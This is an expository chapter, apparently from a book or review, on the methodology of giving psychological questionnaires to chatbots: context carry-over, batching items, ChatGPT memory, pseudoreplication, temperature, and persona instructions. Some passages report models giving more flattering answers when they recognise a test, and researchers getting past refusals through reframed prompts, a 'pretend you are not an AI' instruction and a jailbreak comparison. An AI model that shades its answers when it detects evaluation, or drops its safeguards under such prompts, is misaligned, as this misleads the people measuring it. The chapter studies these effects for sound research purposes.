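Text unrelated to the test can also change the score. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard 20-item questionnaire about how anxious the test taker feels at the moment, with total scores from 20 to 80. Between November 2023 and March 2024, GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when it got the questionnaire alone, which counts as little or no anxiety in a person. When it first got a first-person account of a trauma, the average rose to 67.8. The score was 61.6 after an account of a car accident and 77.2 after a military one. Neutral texts raised the score less than any of the traumatic ones.

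The researchers then added a relaxation exercise of about 300 words after the trauma, and the score dropped to the mid-forties. Their paper calls this "taking Chat-GPT to therapy" and uses "anxiety" as a metaphor for the questionnaire answers.

The procedure shows that the effect came from having the trauma text in the context. Each of the 20 items was a separate request to the model, and the researchers' code put the trauma text in front of every one. Distress could not build up from one item to the next, because the model had no access to the previous request. In the relaxation condition, the trauma text was still present, followed by a soothing text. Deleting both texts would have restored the baseline prompt and, at a temperature of zero, roughly the baseline score.

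An ordinary conversation before a test can affect a model's score much as a traumatic story does, and an experimenter is more likely to introduce one by accident. In 100 further therapy sessions, Khadangi and colleagues varied the interviewer's manner and then gave the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire with a maximum score of 21. In people, a score of 10 or more counts as moderate anxiety. The average was 13.1 after a warm interviewer, 14.0 after one who used the techniques of cognitive therapy, and 0.04 after a neutral one. An experimenter who chats pleasantly with a model before testing it may therefore be changing the result. Starting a new chat before the questionnaire would remove that conversation from the context.

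Evidence is mixed on whether a neutral conversation also causes drift, and much of it concerns personas, characters that a researcher instructs a model to play. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models answer an eating disorder questionnaire in character. Scores varied little across 50 separate conversations. For five of six models the standard deviation averaged 2 to 4 percent of the mean, and in 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition all 50 answers were identical. In a second experiment, which used nine exchanges of neutral dialogue within one conversation, scores rose during the conversation in four of five models, so the simulated patients appeared more ill.

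The high agreement between separate chats could not have revealed that rise, because repeating a test in new chats shows only how consistently the model answers at the start of a conversation.

*Stable Personas* (2026) found that drift can also go unnoticed because a model keeps describing itself as the same character while playing it less visibly. The personas rated themselves at several points in a conversation, and observer ratings measured how strongly the persona showed in the model's writing. Between turn 6 and turn 18, the self-ratings barely changed, shifting by 0.20 at most. Over the same turns, the observer ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the instructions described the character. A self-report questionnaire at the end of the conversation would not have detected this decline.

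The subject of the conversation can matter as well as its length. In 2024, *Stick to your Role!* had models play sets of characters, hold short conversations on different topics and then answer a questionnaire about values. It measured whether the characters who scored highest on a value after one topic still did so after another. Every model was less stable than people are, even though the comparison favored the models. *PTCBENCH* (2026) tested current systems without an assigned character. It found a personality profile that was reproducible under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt placed the system in a particular location or described an event. The shifts were fairly small for plain models and much larger for AutoGen, a framework for building agents. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by almost 20 in several locations, compared with about 4 to 6 for a similar framework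 called CAMEL.

### Several items in one prompt

A researcher can open a new chat for every prompt and still have items affect one another, if the prompt contains more than one. When $n$ items arrive together, the software draws the $k$-th answer from

$$P(a_k \mid I, q_1, \ldots, q_n, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1})$$

Now even the first answer depends on the last question.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) split a 100-item personality questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 items and opened a new session for each batch. The models described themselves more flatteringly as the batches grew. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 with one item per prompt to 2.02 with twenty, and its scores for the four traits that people consider desirable rose by 0.73 to 0.96. The average change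 was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

Salecha and colleagues tested eight models with one item per prompt and with ten, and all eight models' scores shifted in the same direction. The shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but only 0.18 for Llama 2. Scores generally shifted more in larger and newer models.

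The likely reason is that the models can tell what the test is when they see several items together. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. That alone doesn't show that recognizing the survey changes the answers, but when the researchers sent GPT-4 a single item and told it that the item came from a personality survey, its answers shifted by about as much as with five items. Shuffling and paraphrasing the items made little difference. Reversing the wording of all the items cut the effect by about half, so a tendency to agree with any statement explains at most part of it.

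The one-item scores are not necessarily the true ones. GPT-4's averages with one item per prompt lay between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the middle of the scale. These may be more candid answers, or they may be noncommittal ones that the model gives when the prompt provides little context. The result still shows that a report of a chatbot's personality is incomplete without the number of items per prompt.

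The format still affects newer chatbots' scores, but in different directions. Khadangi and colleagues gave their questionnaires to chatbots from the GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 generations, sending either one item per turn or the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. The table shows the chatbots' scores on two tests, the GAD-7 and a worry questionnaire scored from 16 to 80.

| Chatbot and mode | GAD-7, one item per turn | GAD-7, all at once | Worry, one item per turn | Worry, all at once |
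|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 | 80 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 | 47 | 16 |
| Grok, 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 27 | 16 |
| Grok, 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 | 51 | 46 |
| Gemini, 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 76 | 80 |
| Gemini, 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 49 | 76 |

ChatGPT in its Extended Thinking mode went from the highest possible score to the lowest when it was shown the whole worry questionnaire. Khadangi and colleagues attribute such drops to recognition, since ChatGPT and Grok often named the test when they were shown all of it. But Gemini's scores went up even though it often recognized the questionnaires too, so recognition evidently isn't enough to produce the flattering answers, though it may be necessary. The researchers give only one score per combination for this comparison, with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

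In these sessions, the items arrived one per turn in the same chat, so the therapy conversation and the earlier items stayed in the context. The high scores in the first column were obtained with that history present, and they might be quite different if the context were reset before each item.

### What a new chat leaves in place

A reset removes the earlier turns from the context. Several other things that can affect a score remain:

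- The trained model is the same, including anything it learned about the test during training.
- The company's system prompt is still there.
- Account settings still apply, such as standing instructions about how the chatbot should answer.
- Saved memory may bring in information from earlier chats.
- Web search, where it is switched on, may let the chatbot look up the test and its scoring manual in the middle of a run.
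- The company may have replaced the model since the last run.

Of the items on this list, memory most directly undoes a reset. Strachan and colleagues could write that ChatGPT kept nothing from one chat to the next because they collected their data in 2023, before OpenAI announced a memory feature in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region, though it doesn't retain every detail. With memory on, a psychologist who spends a week discussing false-belief stories with ChatGPT and then tests it on one in a new chat may not be testing a naive participant. The fifteenth run of a test may also draw on the first fourteen.

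For a while, OpenAI's temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, were a simple way to have a conversation without memory. OpenAI's announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, recommended them for this purpose. An OpenAI help page for the Mac app still describes a temporary chat as "a blank slate", although according to the same page ChatGPT will follow any custom instructions.

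Users can now choose between two kinds of temporary chat, an option that Notebookcheck saw on a free account in late August 2026. OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ* explains that a "Personalized" chat can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, while an "Unpersonalized" one uses none of them. Users must choose before the conversation begins and can't switch later. Neither kind adds new memories while the chat remains temporary. An experimenter who reports only that each run took place in a temporary chat therefore hasn't told readers whether the chatbot could use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins.

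Even in an unpersonalized chat, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations. This hardly matters for a false-belief story. But some depression questionnaires ask about self-harm, and an experimenter can't rule out from OpenAI's description that a question like that would count as a high-risk situation.

Using a programming interface avoids most of these problems, because the researcher's own code usually assembles the context and can save an exact copy. The answers can still vary, however. When Sandhan and colleagues sent GPT-3.5-Turbo the same items three times in new contexts at a temperature of zero, all three answers matched on only 87 percent of the items.

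Changes of model are harder to control on a chat website. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared successive versions of three families of chatbots on 40 traits of style and manner. The largest difference between versions on each trait averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both the Gemini and Anthropic models. If a website moves from one named release to the next between two runs, such differences will look like instability in a single model. Researchers can guard against this by recording the date and version of every run and, where possible, interleaving the conditions they want to compare, so that an update affects all of them alike.

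### When the task needs the earlier turns

Starting a new chat for each item gives a chatbot a different task from the one people do. In the main experiment of Strachan and colleagues, participants worked through the items one page at a time and could remember the earlier ones. For personality questionnaires, the difference may matter little on the human side, since Sandhan and colleagues cite research from 2013 in which people's results stayed much the same when the order of the items changed. The cleanest solution is to give each person a single item too, but that takes many more participants. Covering 18 items this way took 900 people, compared with 250 for the five full tests.

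Sandhan and colleagues also object to resetting the chat before every questionnaire item. They call this a "Disney World test", because a chatbot in real use nearly always has a conversation behind it. This is a good reason to test chatbots within long conversations, since a tutor's manner in the first minute of a lesson is of limited interest if it changes by the twentieth. However, a transcript full of questionnaire items is not much like a lesson either. Comparing answers to the same items with and without the history at least gives an estimate of how much earlier items affect later answers.

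Some experiments study the carry-over itself. People who write an essay in favor of a position tend to move toward it afterwards, especially if they feel they chose to write it. Psychologists usually explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested for a similar effect in GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive or a negative essay about Vladimir Putin and then gave its opinion of him. Its opinion moved in the direction of the essay, and moved considerably more when the prompt appeared to let the model choose which essay to write.

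If a new chat had been started between the essay and the opinion question, GPT-4o would have had no essay to be consistent with, and the effect could not have appeared. The result is hard to interpret because the essay was still in the context. A person who writes such an essay may change their mind and keep the new attitude afterwards. But models tend to continue in line with earlier text, as the planted questionnaire answers showed, and that tendency could explain the basic shift in GPT-4o's opinion. It explains the effect of choice less easily, since the context contained an essay whether or not GPT-4o was offered a choice. However, the wording that offered the choice was also in the context and could have affected its answer.

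Lehr and colleagues call the result a functional analog of humanlike selfhood and leave open how closely the process resembles attitude change in people. An experimenter could narrow the possibilities by testing whether the essay has the same effect when the model is told somebody else wrote it. In this kind of study, the reset belongs between complete runs, so that an essay praising Putin is no longer in the context when the model writes one against him.

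## Why repeated runs are not separate participants

If an experimenter resets the context between runs, the runs do not influence one another, but 15 runs of a test on one model are not 15 separate participants. Researchers still use the vocabulary of human studies. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, used an earlier dataset with 60 "LLM-participants" per model to check whether its main study had enough of them.

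### What differs from one run to the next

When 15 people take a test, their scores vary partly because the people differ in upbringing, schooling, ability and mood on the day. Fifteen runs of one model all use the same numbers learned in training. If the prompt is also the same, the runs differ only because the software picks tokens at random and because of small irregularities in the computation. The nearest human equivalent would be to ask one person the same question 15 times and erase their memory after each answer.

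Lin grants that runs in fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. A researcher who counts them as participants therefore overstates the sample size and gets confidence intervals that are too narrow, a mistake called pseudoreplication. Lin compares it to an experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but only one participant.

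A significance test measures how surprising a result would be if it were due to chance. In a sample of people, the chance is in who happened to sign up for the study, while in repeated runs it is in which tokens the software happened to draw. So if 15 runs of GPT-4 differ significantly from 50 people, the researcher may conclude that GPT-4, with that prompt and those settings, scores differently on average from the population those people came from. The test doesn't show that language models in general do, or that GPT-4 would with a different prompt.

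*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment from psycholinguistics that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. A second picks other nouns and verbs and finds the opposite, also significantly. Each has tested many people but generalizes from one small set of words to all nouns and verbs. An experimenter who runs one prompt a thousand times has a similar problem, because the repeated runs don't show whether the result holds for other prompts.

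### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives a model a test with three wordings of the instructions and runs each wording 15 times. The standard deviation is 8 points between wordings and 4 points between runs of the same wording. The variances are therefore 64 and 16, which add up to 80. A researcher who treats all 45 runs as independent calculates the standard error of the average score as

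$$\sqrt{\frac{80}{45}} \approx 1.3$$

But there are only three wordings, so the variance between wordings should be divided by 3:

$$\sqrt{\frac{64}{3} + \frac{16}{45}} \approx 4.7$$

Suppose the model averages 5 points more than people do. If we ignore the uncertainty in the human average for simplicity, the difference is almost four standard errors using the first figure, which looks conclusive. Using the second, it is about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

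The larger figure is the right one for a claim about how this model scores under wordings of this kind. The smaller figure supports at most a claim about these three exact wordings, and even for that it is larger than necessary, because the only uncertainty would come from the runs, which gives $\sqrt{16/45} \approx 0.6$. The smaller figure would be correct for the broader claim if the researcher had used 45 different wordings and run each once. Neither figure supports a claim about other models.

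The table shows the standard error for several designs, using the same two variances.

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 5 | 45 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3 | 45 | 2.1 |
| 45 | 1 | 45 | 1.3 |

Almost 3,000 extra runs hardly help, while spreading the original 45 over more wordings helps a lot.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, takes from Kish. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average:

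$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the number of observations per cluster, and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. In the example, each wording is a cluster of 15 runs and $\rho$ is 64/80, or 0.8, so the design effect is 12.2. The 45 runs give about as much information as 3.7 independent observations. Even the standard error of 4.7 slightly understates the uncertainty, since the researcher has to estimate the spread between wordings from only three of them. With the usual small-sample correction, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 20 points on either side of the average.

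These numbers are invented, but errors of this size do occur. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined studies in which models grade or label text. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than standard errors that accounted for choices such as the prompt and the grading model, compared with 71 percent smaller in the worked example. On a safety benchmark, though, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance, while the choice of grading model contributed 43.8 percent. A researcher can't tell in advance which choice will matter, and can't find out by repeating a single setup.

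### When a thousand runs give one answer

The difference between runs and people is most obvious when the runs hardly vary. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 studies in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people. They ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.0.

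Park and colleagues could not analyze six of the 14 studies as planned, because nearly all the runs gave the same answer to a key question. Asked to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star, all 520 runs chose the kiss, whereas people in Many Labs 2 split almost evenly. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model treated questions of taste and morality as if they had one correct answer. In one study, they also told the model that it was a person with a particular age, religion and education, but all 982 runs still said that pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people was wrong.

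In another study, the model described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6 percent of 1,030 runs. If those runs were people, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the order of the political options, the model described itself as strongly liberal in 99.3 percent of runs. It picked whichever option came last in nearly every run. The thousand runs measured very precisely how the model responded to one ordering of the options, but the researchers would have learned almost as much from ten.

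GPT-3.5 replicated the original findings in three of the eight studies that could be analyzed (37.5 percent). The human participants in Many Labs 2 had replicated four of the same eight, a difference of one study.

Later replications have been more successful by their own count. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in dozens of published experiments, and 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. GPT-4 also tended to produce larger effects than people did, and it produced significant results where the original studies had found none. This is what one would expect if its answers vary too little, because even a trivial difference between two conditions becomes significant when the answers within each condition are nearly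 the same.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) studied the lack of variation directly in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. They gave the same 14 studies to GPT-4o and three small open models at several temperatures, collecting 1,000 responses for each setup. At low temperatures, the answers often varied so little that the researchers could not calculate an effect size. Psychologists commonly express an effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation doubles the effect size. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, the effect size exceeded 4 in twelve cases and reached 21.6 in one. In the whole human sample of Many Labs 2, the effect size for the trolley problem was 1.35, among the largest in that project.

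Raising the temperature increased the spread but did not turn the runs into a human sample. At 1.5, two of the models produced so much nonsense that only five of the 14 studies were usable. A study's result could also depend on the temperature, a setting that human participants don't have. In three cases, an effect was significant in one direction at one temperature and significant in the opposite direction at another. Of the findings that had held up with people, Llama 3 replicated 13 percent at a temperature of 0.1 and 50 percent at 1.0.

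Newer models don't all give uniform answers. In *Stable Personas*, each model's default persona rated itself in 20 conversations. At the same point in the conversation, the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.89 for GPT 5.1 and 3.09 for DeepSeek. The larger spread means that DeepSeek's answers are less predictable, not that its 20 conversations represent a more diverse group of participants.

### Testing the same model again

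If runs are repeated measurements of one test taker, they can at least show how reliable the measurement is. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, gave models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and six more models in June 2024. They then calculated how well the two sets of answers agreed on each of 21 scales.

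Llama 3 reached at least fair agreement on 17 scales, GPT-4o on 16 and GPT-3.5 on 14, but GPT-4 and Gemini reached it on only five or six. Agreement also depended on the questionnaire. It was mostly good on a standard Big Five personality inventory but close to zero on a short altruism scale.

Some of these low figures reflect only small changes in the answers, because the coefficient compares changes between sessions with differences between items. On the four altruism items, GPT-4o's reported average and spread imply that it gave every item the top rating in one session, and in the other gave one item a 4 and the rest the top rating. That one-point change produced an agreement of zero because the answers hardly varied otherwise. GPT-4 also had an agreement of zero on a scale of public self-consciousness, but this was a serious failure to replicate, since its total must have been 0 in one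 session and 13 in the other.

The five-day gap means less than it would with people, whose mood and circumstances change in that time. Bodroža and colleagues report that no model received an update between the sessions. If so, the two sessions are two runs of the same model, and the experimenters could have done them five minutes apart.

Rewording the items is a harder test than repeating them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on both in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*. The models' scores varied more than people's on retesting, and their answers were inconsistent when the researchers reworded the items.

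*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a software framework that makes such checks easier to run and repeat. In one demonstration, the researchers gave 15 models three versions of the trolley problem, in which diverting a trolley would kill one person but save several. In the first version, the models had to say whether acting was morally permissible. In the second, they had to decide whether to act, and the third moved that decision to an airplane crash. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of responses in favor of acting.

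| Model | Permissible to act | Acts, trolley | Acts, airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 100 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 100 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8 | 30.4 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Schelb and colleagues considered only Llama 3.1 70B and one other model consistent across all three versions. That standard may be a little too strict, since the first two versions ask different things and a person can do something they believe is wrong. The second and third columns are a fairer comparison. Between those two, Qwen 2.5 72B's answers went from unanimous to almost evenly split when the trolley became an airplane.

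Scores also depended on the order of the answer options. The Beck Depression Inventory has 21 questions with four options each, ordered from least to most severe. When Schelb and colleagues reversed the options and relabeled them, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell into a lower severity category, while Qwen's rose slightly. They collected 5,250 responses per model, so random variation between runs can't explain the shift.

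### Why temperature zero proves little

An experimenter can get nearly perfect retest agreement by setting the temperature to zero, because the same prompt should then produce the same answer each time. A program that prints "4" in reply to everything would also agree with itself on every run. In people, agreement between two sessions suggests a stable trait because so much else has changed in the meantime, and repeating a prompt at temperature zero involves no such change.

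A temperature of zero can also hide how close the probabilities of two answers are. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.51 and "2" a probability of 0.49. At temperature zero, it answers 4 every time. If a slight rewording swaps the two probabilities, it answers 2 every time. The researcher sees perfect reliability within each wording and a two-point difference between wordings. At a temperature of 1, the average would have moved only from 3.02 to 2.98, and the spread of answers would have shown that the two were almost equally likely.

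Lin distinguishes three kinds of reliability: agreement between runs of the same prompt, agreement between different wordings, and stability across settings and model versions. Setting the temperature to zero affects only the first, and doesn't guarantee it. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at a temperature of zero.

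### When runs are enough

Repeated runs are still a good sample of one model's answers to one prompt. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) defends their use, arguing that although entities simulated on the same model are not independent, a researcher can safely generalize to that model with the same settings and similar prompts.

Repeated runs of one model are enough for some purposes. A company about to release a chatbot with fixed instructions may want to know how often it gives a dangerous reply to a particular question. If 30 of 1,000 runs produce a dangerous reply, the estimated rate is 3 percent, give or take about one percentage point, and the company doesn't need to test other models. Repeated runs can also show that something is possible, such as a model passing a false-belief test, provided that the model passes reliably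 and the test is sound.

In such cases, the number of runs should depend on how precise the estimate has to be. Lin suggests adding runs until the 95 percent confidence interval is narrow enough, for example 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. A very consistent model might need five runs, while an erratic one might need a hundred.

When a researcher compares two conditions within one model, whether repeated runs are enough depends on what the prompts are meant to represent. The researcher can use repeated runs to find out whether these two exact prompts lead to different answers. But if the prompts stand for something more general, such as a threatening and a friendly situation, the researcher has only one example of each. As with the nouns and verbs, more runs won't show whether the difference holds for other examples.

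### Sampling wordings, models and runs together

Broader claims need a design that varies everything the claim is supposed to cover. The usual choice is a crossed design, in which the experimenter gives every wording to every model and repeats each combination several times. With $M$ models, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each combination, the standard error of the overall average is given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model} \times \text{wording}}}{MV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{MVR}$$

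The third term is needed because a wording that raises one model's score may lower another's. Extra runs shrink only the last term. For a single fixed model, the first term disappears, the two wording terms merge, and the formula gives 4.7, as in the worked example. Test items are also a sample, so a fuller version includes terms for them. *Brittlebench* (2026), for instance, divides the variation in a model's accuracy among items, altered prompts and runs.

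This approach is called generalizability theory, and psychologists developed it for human raters, tasks and occasions. The researcher estimates each variance from a crossed pilot study, then predicts how precise other designs would be. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a simulated example in which models grade 120 short texts by language learners. Five runs of the same model and prompt agree closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. When differences between prompts and models count as error, however, the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74. Averaging five runs raises it to 0.78, while averaging only four ratings from two prompts and two models raises it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't measure how large the effects are in real models.

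Messing's results on the safety benchmark support this with real data. Using three prompts and three grading models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions of everything cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5 percent.

Whether to treat models as a sample from a larger population depends on the claim. If a researcher cares only about three particular models, Kishore would treat them as fixed, which raises the reliability of the design with four prompts from 0.93 to 0.98. For claims about language models in general, three is far too few. Lin would treat results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only. Even with 11 to 20 models, according to *GYROval*, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent have an actual rate of 8 to 12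 percent. Models also resemble one another because developers train them on overlapping data, so twenty models may amount to fewer than twenty independent cases. The small number of models also limits factor analysis across models, which researchers use to check whether a questionnaire has the same structure in models as in people.

Wordings are much easier to add. Kishore recommends using six to ten and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. The check matters because the researcher decides which wordings count as the same question. Ten near-identical paraphrases will make almost any model look stable, while a paraphrase that adds a new criterion is a different test, so the variation it causes is not evidence that the model is unstable.

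## What "answer as a human would" makes the chatbot do

Telling a chatbot to "answer as a human would" changes whom its answers describe, even if every test item stays the same. Researchers mostly added the instruction because without it they often got no score.

### Getting an answer at all

In April 2023, the psychologist Dominique Makowski pasted a short personality questionnaire into ChatGPT and asked how accurately each statement described it. In most cases ChatGPT replied that it couldn't answer because an AI has no personality. According to Reality Bending, Makowski then wrote a prompt about AI research and safety that asked for "trends" in the training data instead of a personality. ChatGPT sometimes answered this prompt, and its answers scored as agreeable and honest. Makowski remarked that it was unclear what this personality profile described. The new prompt got past the refusals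 partly because it asked a different question, about trends in text written by many people rather than about ChatGPT itself.

In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), Speed asked GPT-3.5 to "pretend you are not an AI model" before giving it personality tests. It always agreed, but Speed sometimes had to remind it later. The older GPT-3 followed the instruction for two or three items, then went back to responding that it had no feelings. GPT-4 prefaced its answers with remarks about a simulated human perspective.

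When Speed asked GPT-3.5 what it was doing, it sometimes replied that it had created a persona with positive human traits, and sometimes that it was answering the way it thought a human would. A chatbot's explanation of its own answers is weak evidence of how it produced them, but these two explanations describe different tasks, and Speed's wording was compatible with both.

Speed then asked for a persona with negative traits and repeated the tests on the same day. The narcissism score, which was above the human average in every other session, fell well below it. Scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy rose to just above average. The profile evidently depended on the persona at least as much as on the model.

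The chatbots also stopped pretending to be human. On July 28, GPT-3.5 began refusing on ethical grounds partway through a clinical questionnaire, and Speed gave up at item 190 of 567. A week later, GPT-4 replied that it could not and should not pretend to be human.

In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues measured how much a gentler instruction helps. They gave six chatbots 777 questionnaire items, first with only the original instructions, then with a short prompt added in front that cast the chatbot as a respondent in a psychological survey and asked for answers "based on your genuine feelings and thoughts". For comparison, they tried a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. The table shows the percentage of usable answers.

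| Chatbot | Original instructions | Survey respondent | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.9 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4 | 56.5 | 97.7 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 92.2 | 85.4 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 78.7 | 86.1 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6 | 92.1 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.3 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Average | 70.1 | 90.4 | 81.5 |

The survey prompt also moved the scores less than the jailbreak did. With the survey prompt, the subscales that rose gained an average of 3.3 percent of the maximum score, and those that fell lost an average of 2.1 percent. With the jailbreak, the average gain was 9.8 percent and the average loss was 6.9 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, 3.3 percent is a little under a quarter of a point, which Xie and colleagues consider a reasonable margin of error.

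However, they could only compare items that a chatbot had answered both with and without the prompt. This excluded items the chatbot refused to answer without the prompt, which are where one would most expect the prompt to matter. Opposite shifts within a subscale also cancel out in this calculation. The true effect on the scores may therefore be larger than the measured effect.

Newer chatbots seem to decline to answer less often. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) sent 1,443 questionnaire items to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked for a single number each time. When the prompt didn't specify who was answering, 7.1 percent of the answers were missing or unusable. Asking for the answer of a "prototypical human" reduced this to 3.1 percent. Asking the model to answer as itself, using whatever in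 its own workings came closest to the human experience, reduced it to 3.3 percent, though that prompt also explicitly discouraged refusals, which may explain some of the reduction. Even so, a researcher who only wants usable answers no longer has to ask most chatbots to pretend to be human.

The remaining missing answers are unevenly spread across questionnaires. With no framing, 32 of the 50 models gave a usable answer to every item in a 41-item questionnaire about the need for certainty, but only nine did so for an anxiety questionnaire of about the same length. A study that drops incomplete questionnaires would therefore report anxiety scores for only an unusual minority of models.

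A chatbot may also accept some roles and reject others. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an 18-item questionnaire under three assigned identities but refused under a fourth, a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. It refused in all 173 recorded attempts, objecting to the identity rather than the questions.

### Three readings of one instruction

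Suppose the item is "I worry about things", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A chatbot that has been told to answer as a human would could do any of the following:

- It could give its own usual answer, treating the instruction as mere permission to respond. A chatbot trained to come across as calm might say 1.
- It could estimate what a typical person would say, and answer 3.
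- It could act a character, such as a father waiting for his daughter's test results, and answer 5.

These numbers are invented, but each answer is a reasonable response to the instruction. An experimenter might score all of them as the chatbot's neuroticism, but only the 1 could plausibly describe the chatbot.

Estimating and acting should also give different results over repeated runs. If people's ratings of the item average 3 and range from 1 to 5, a good estimator gives 3 every time. A good simulation of people would answer as a different person in each run and so reproduce the range. The near-unanimous answers that Park and colleagues got from GPT-3.5 look more like estimates than like answers from a thousand different people, although the questions asked for one person's choice.

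An estimator that works item by item also describes somebody who hardly exists. Take a questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no items, and suppose that 70 percent of people give the more common answer to each. If the items are unrelated, the share of people who give the common answer to all 20 is

$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$$

or fewer than one in a thousand. Real items are related, so the true share would be higher, but a chatbot that always picks the common answer will still look more ordinary than nearly all ordinary people.

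On a performance test, a wrong answer can be the better way to follow an instruction to answer as a human would. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. A chatbot that says 10 when given this instruction may be bad at arithmetic or may have correctly predicted a common mistake, but the usual scoring key gives it no points in either case.

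### The role-play account and the stable default

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, would object to separating the chatbot's own answer from a character's. They argue that the chatbot has no authentic voice underneath and that "it is role-play all the way down". A chat typically begins with a system prompt that introduces a helpful AI assistant, so the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. On this account, the calm answer to "I worry about things" is already a character's answer, and the instruction to answer as a human replaces that character with another.

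Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a chatbot playing a part differs from an actor who studies the part in advance. When asked to think of an object, the chatbot keeps each answer consistent with its earlier ones and picks an object that fits them all only at the end. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object. They add that a chatbot could avoid this by recording the object in hidden text. Many current chatbots do write hidden reasoning before they reply.

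The "human" in Speed's sessions was similarly incomplete. One item on the self-esteem test asks whether the test taker ever wishes not to be male, or not to be female, so Speed first had to ask the chatbot what gender its pretend self was. It was male in three administrations and female in three, one of the six being with a different chatbot. The test has separate norms for men and women, so the choice of gender could affect how a researcher interprets the score.

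A chatbot can take on a human role without being told to. In therapy sessions run by Khadangi and colleagues, a warm interviewer produced high anxiety scores and a neutral one produced almost none. Answers contained an average of 2.13 human-like phrases with the warm interviewer and 0.53 with the neutral one. The chatbots recognized and named the anxiety questionnaire in every session, but still answered it in keeping with the conversation.

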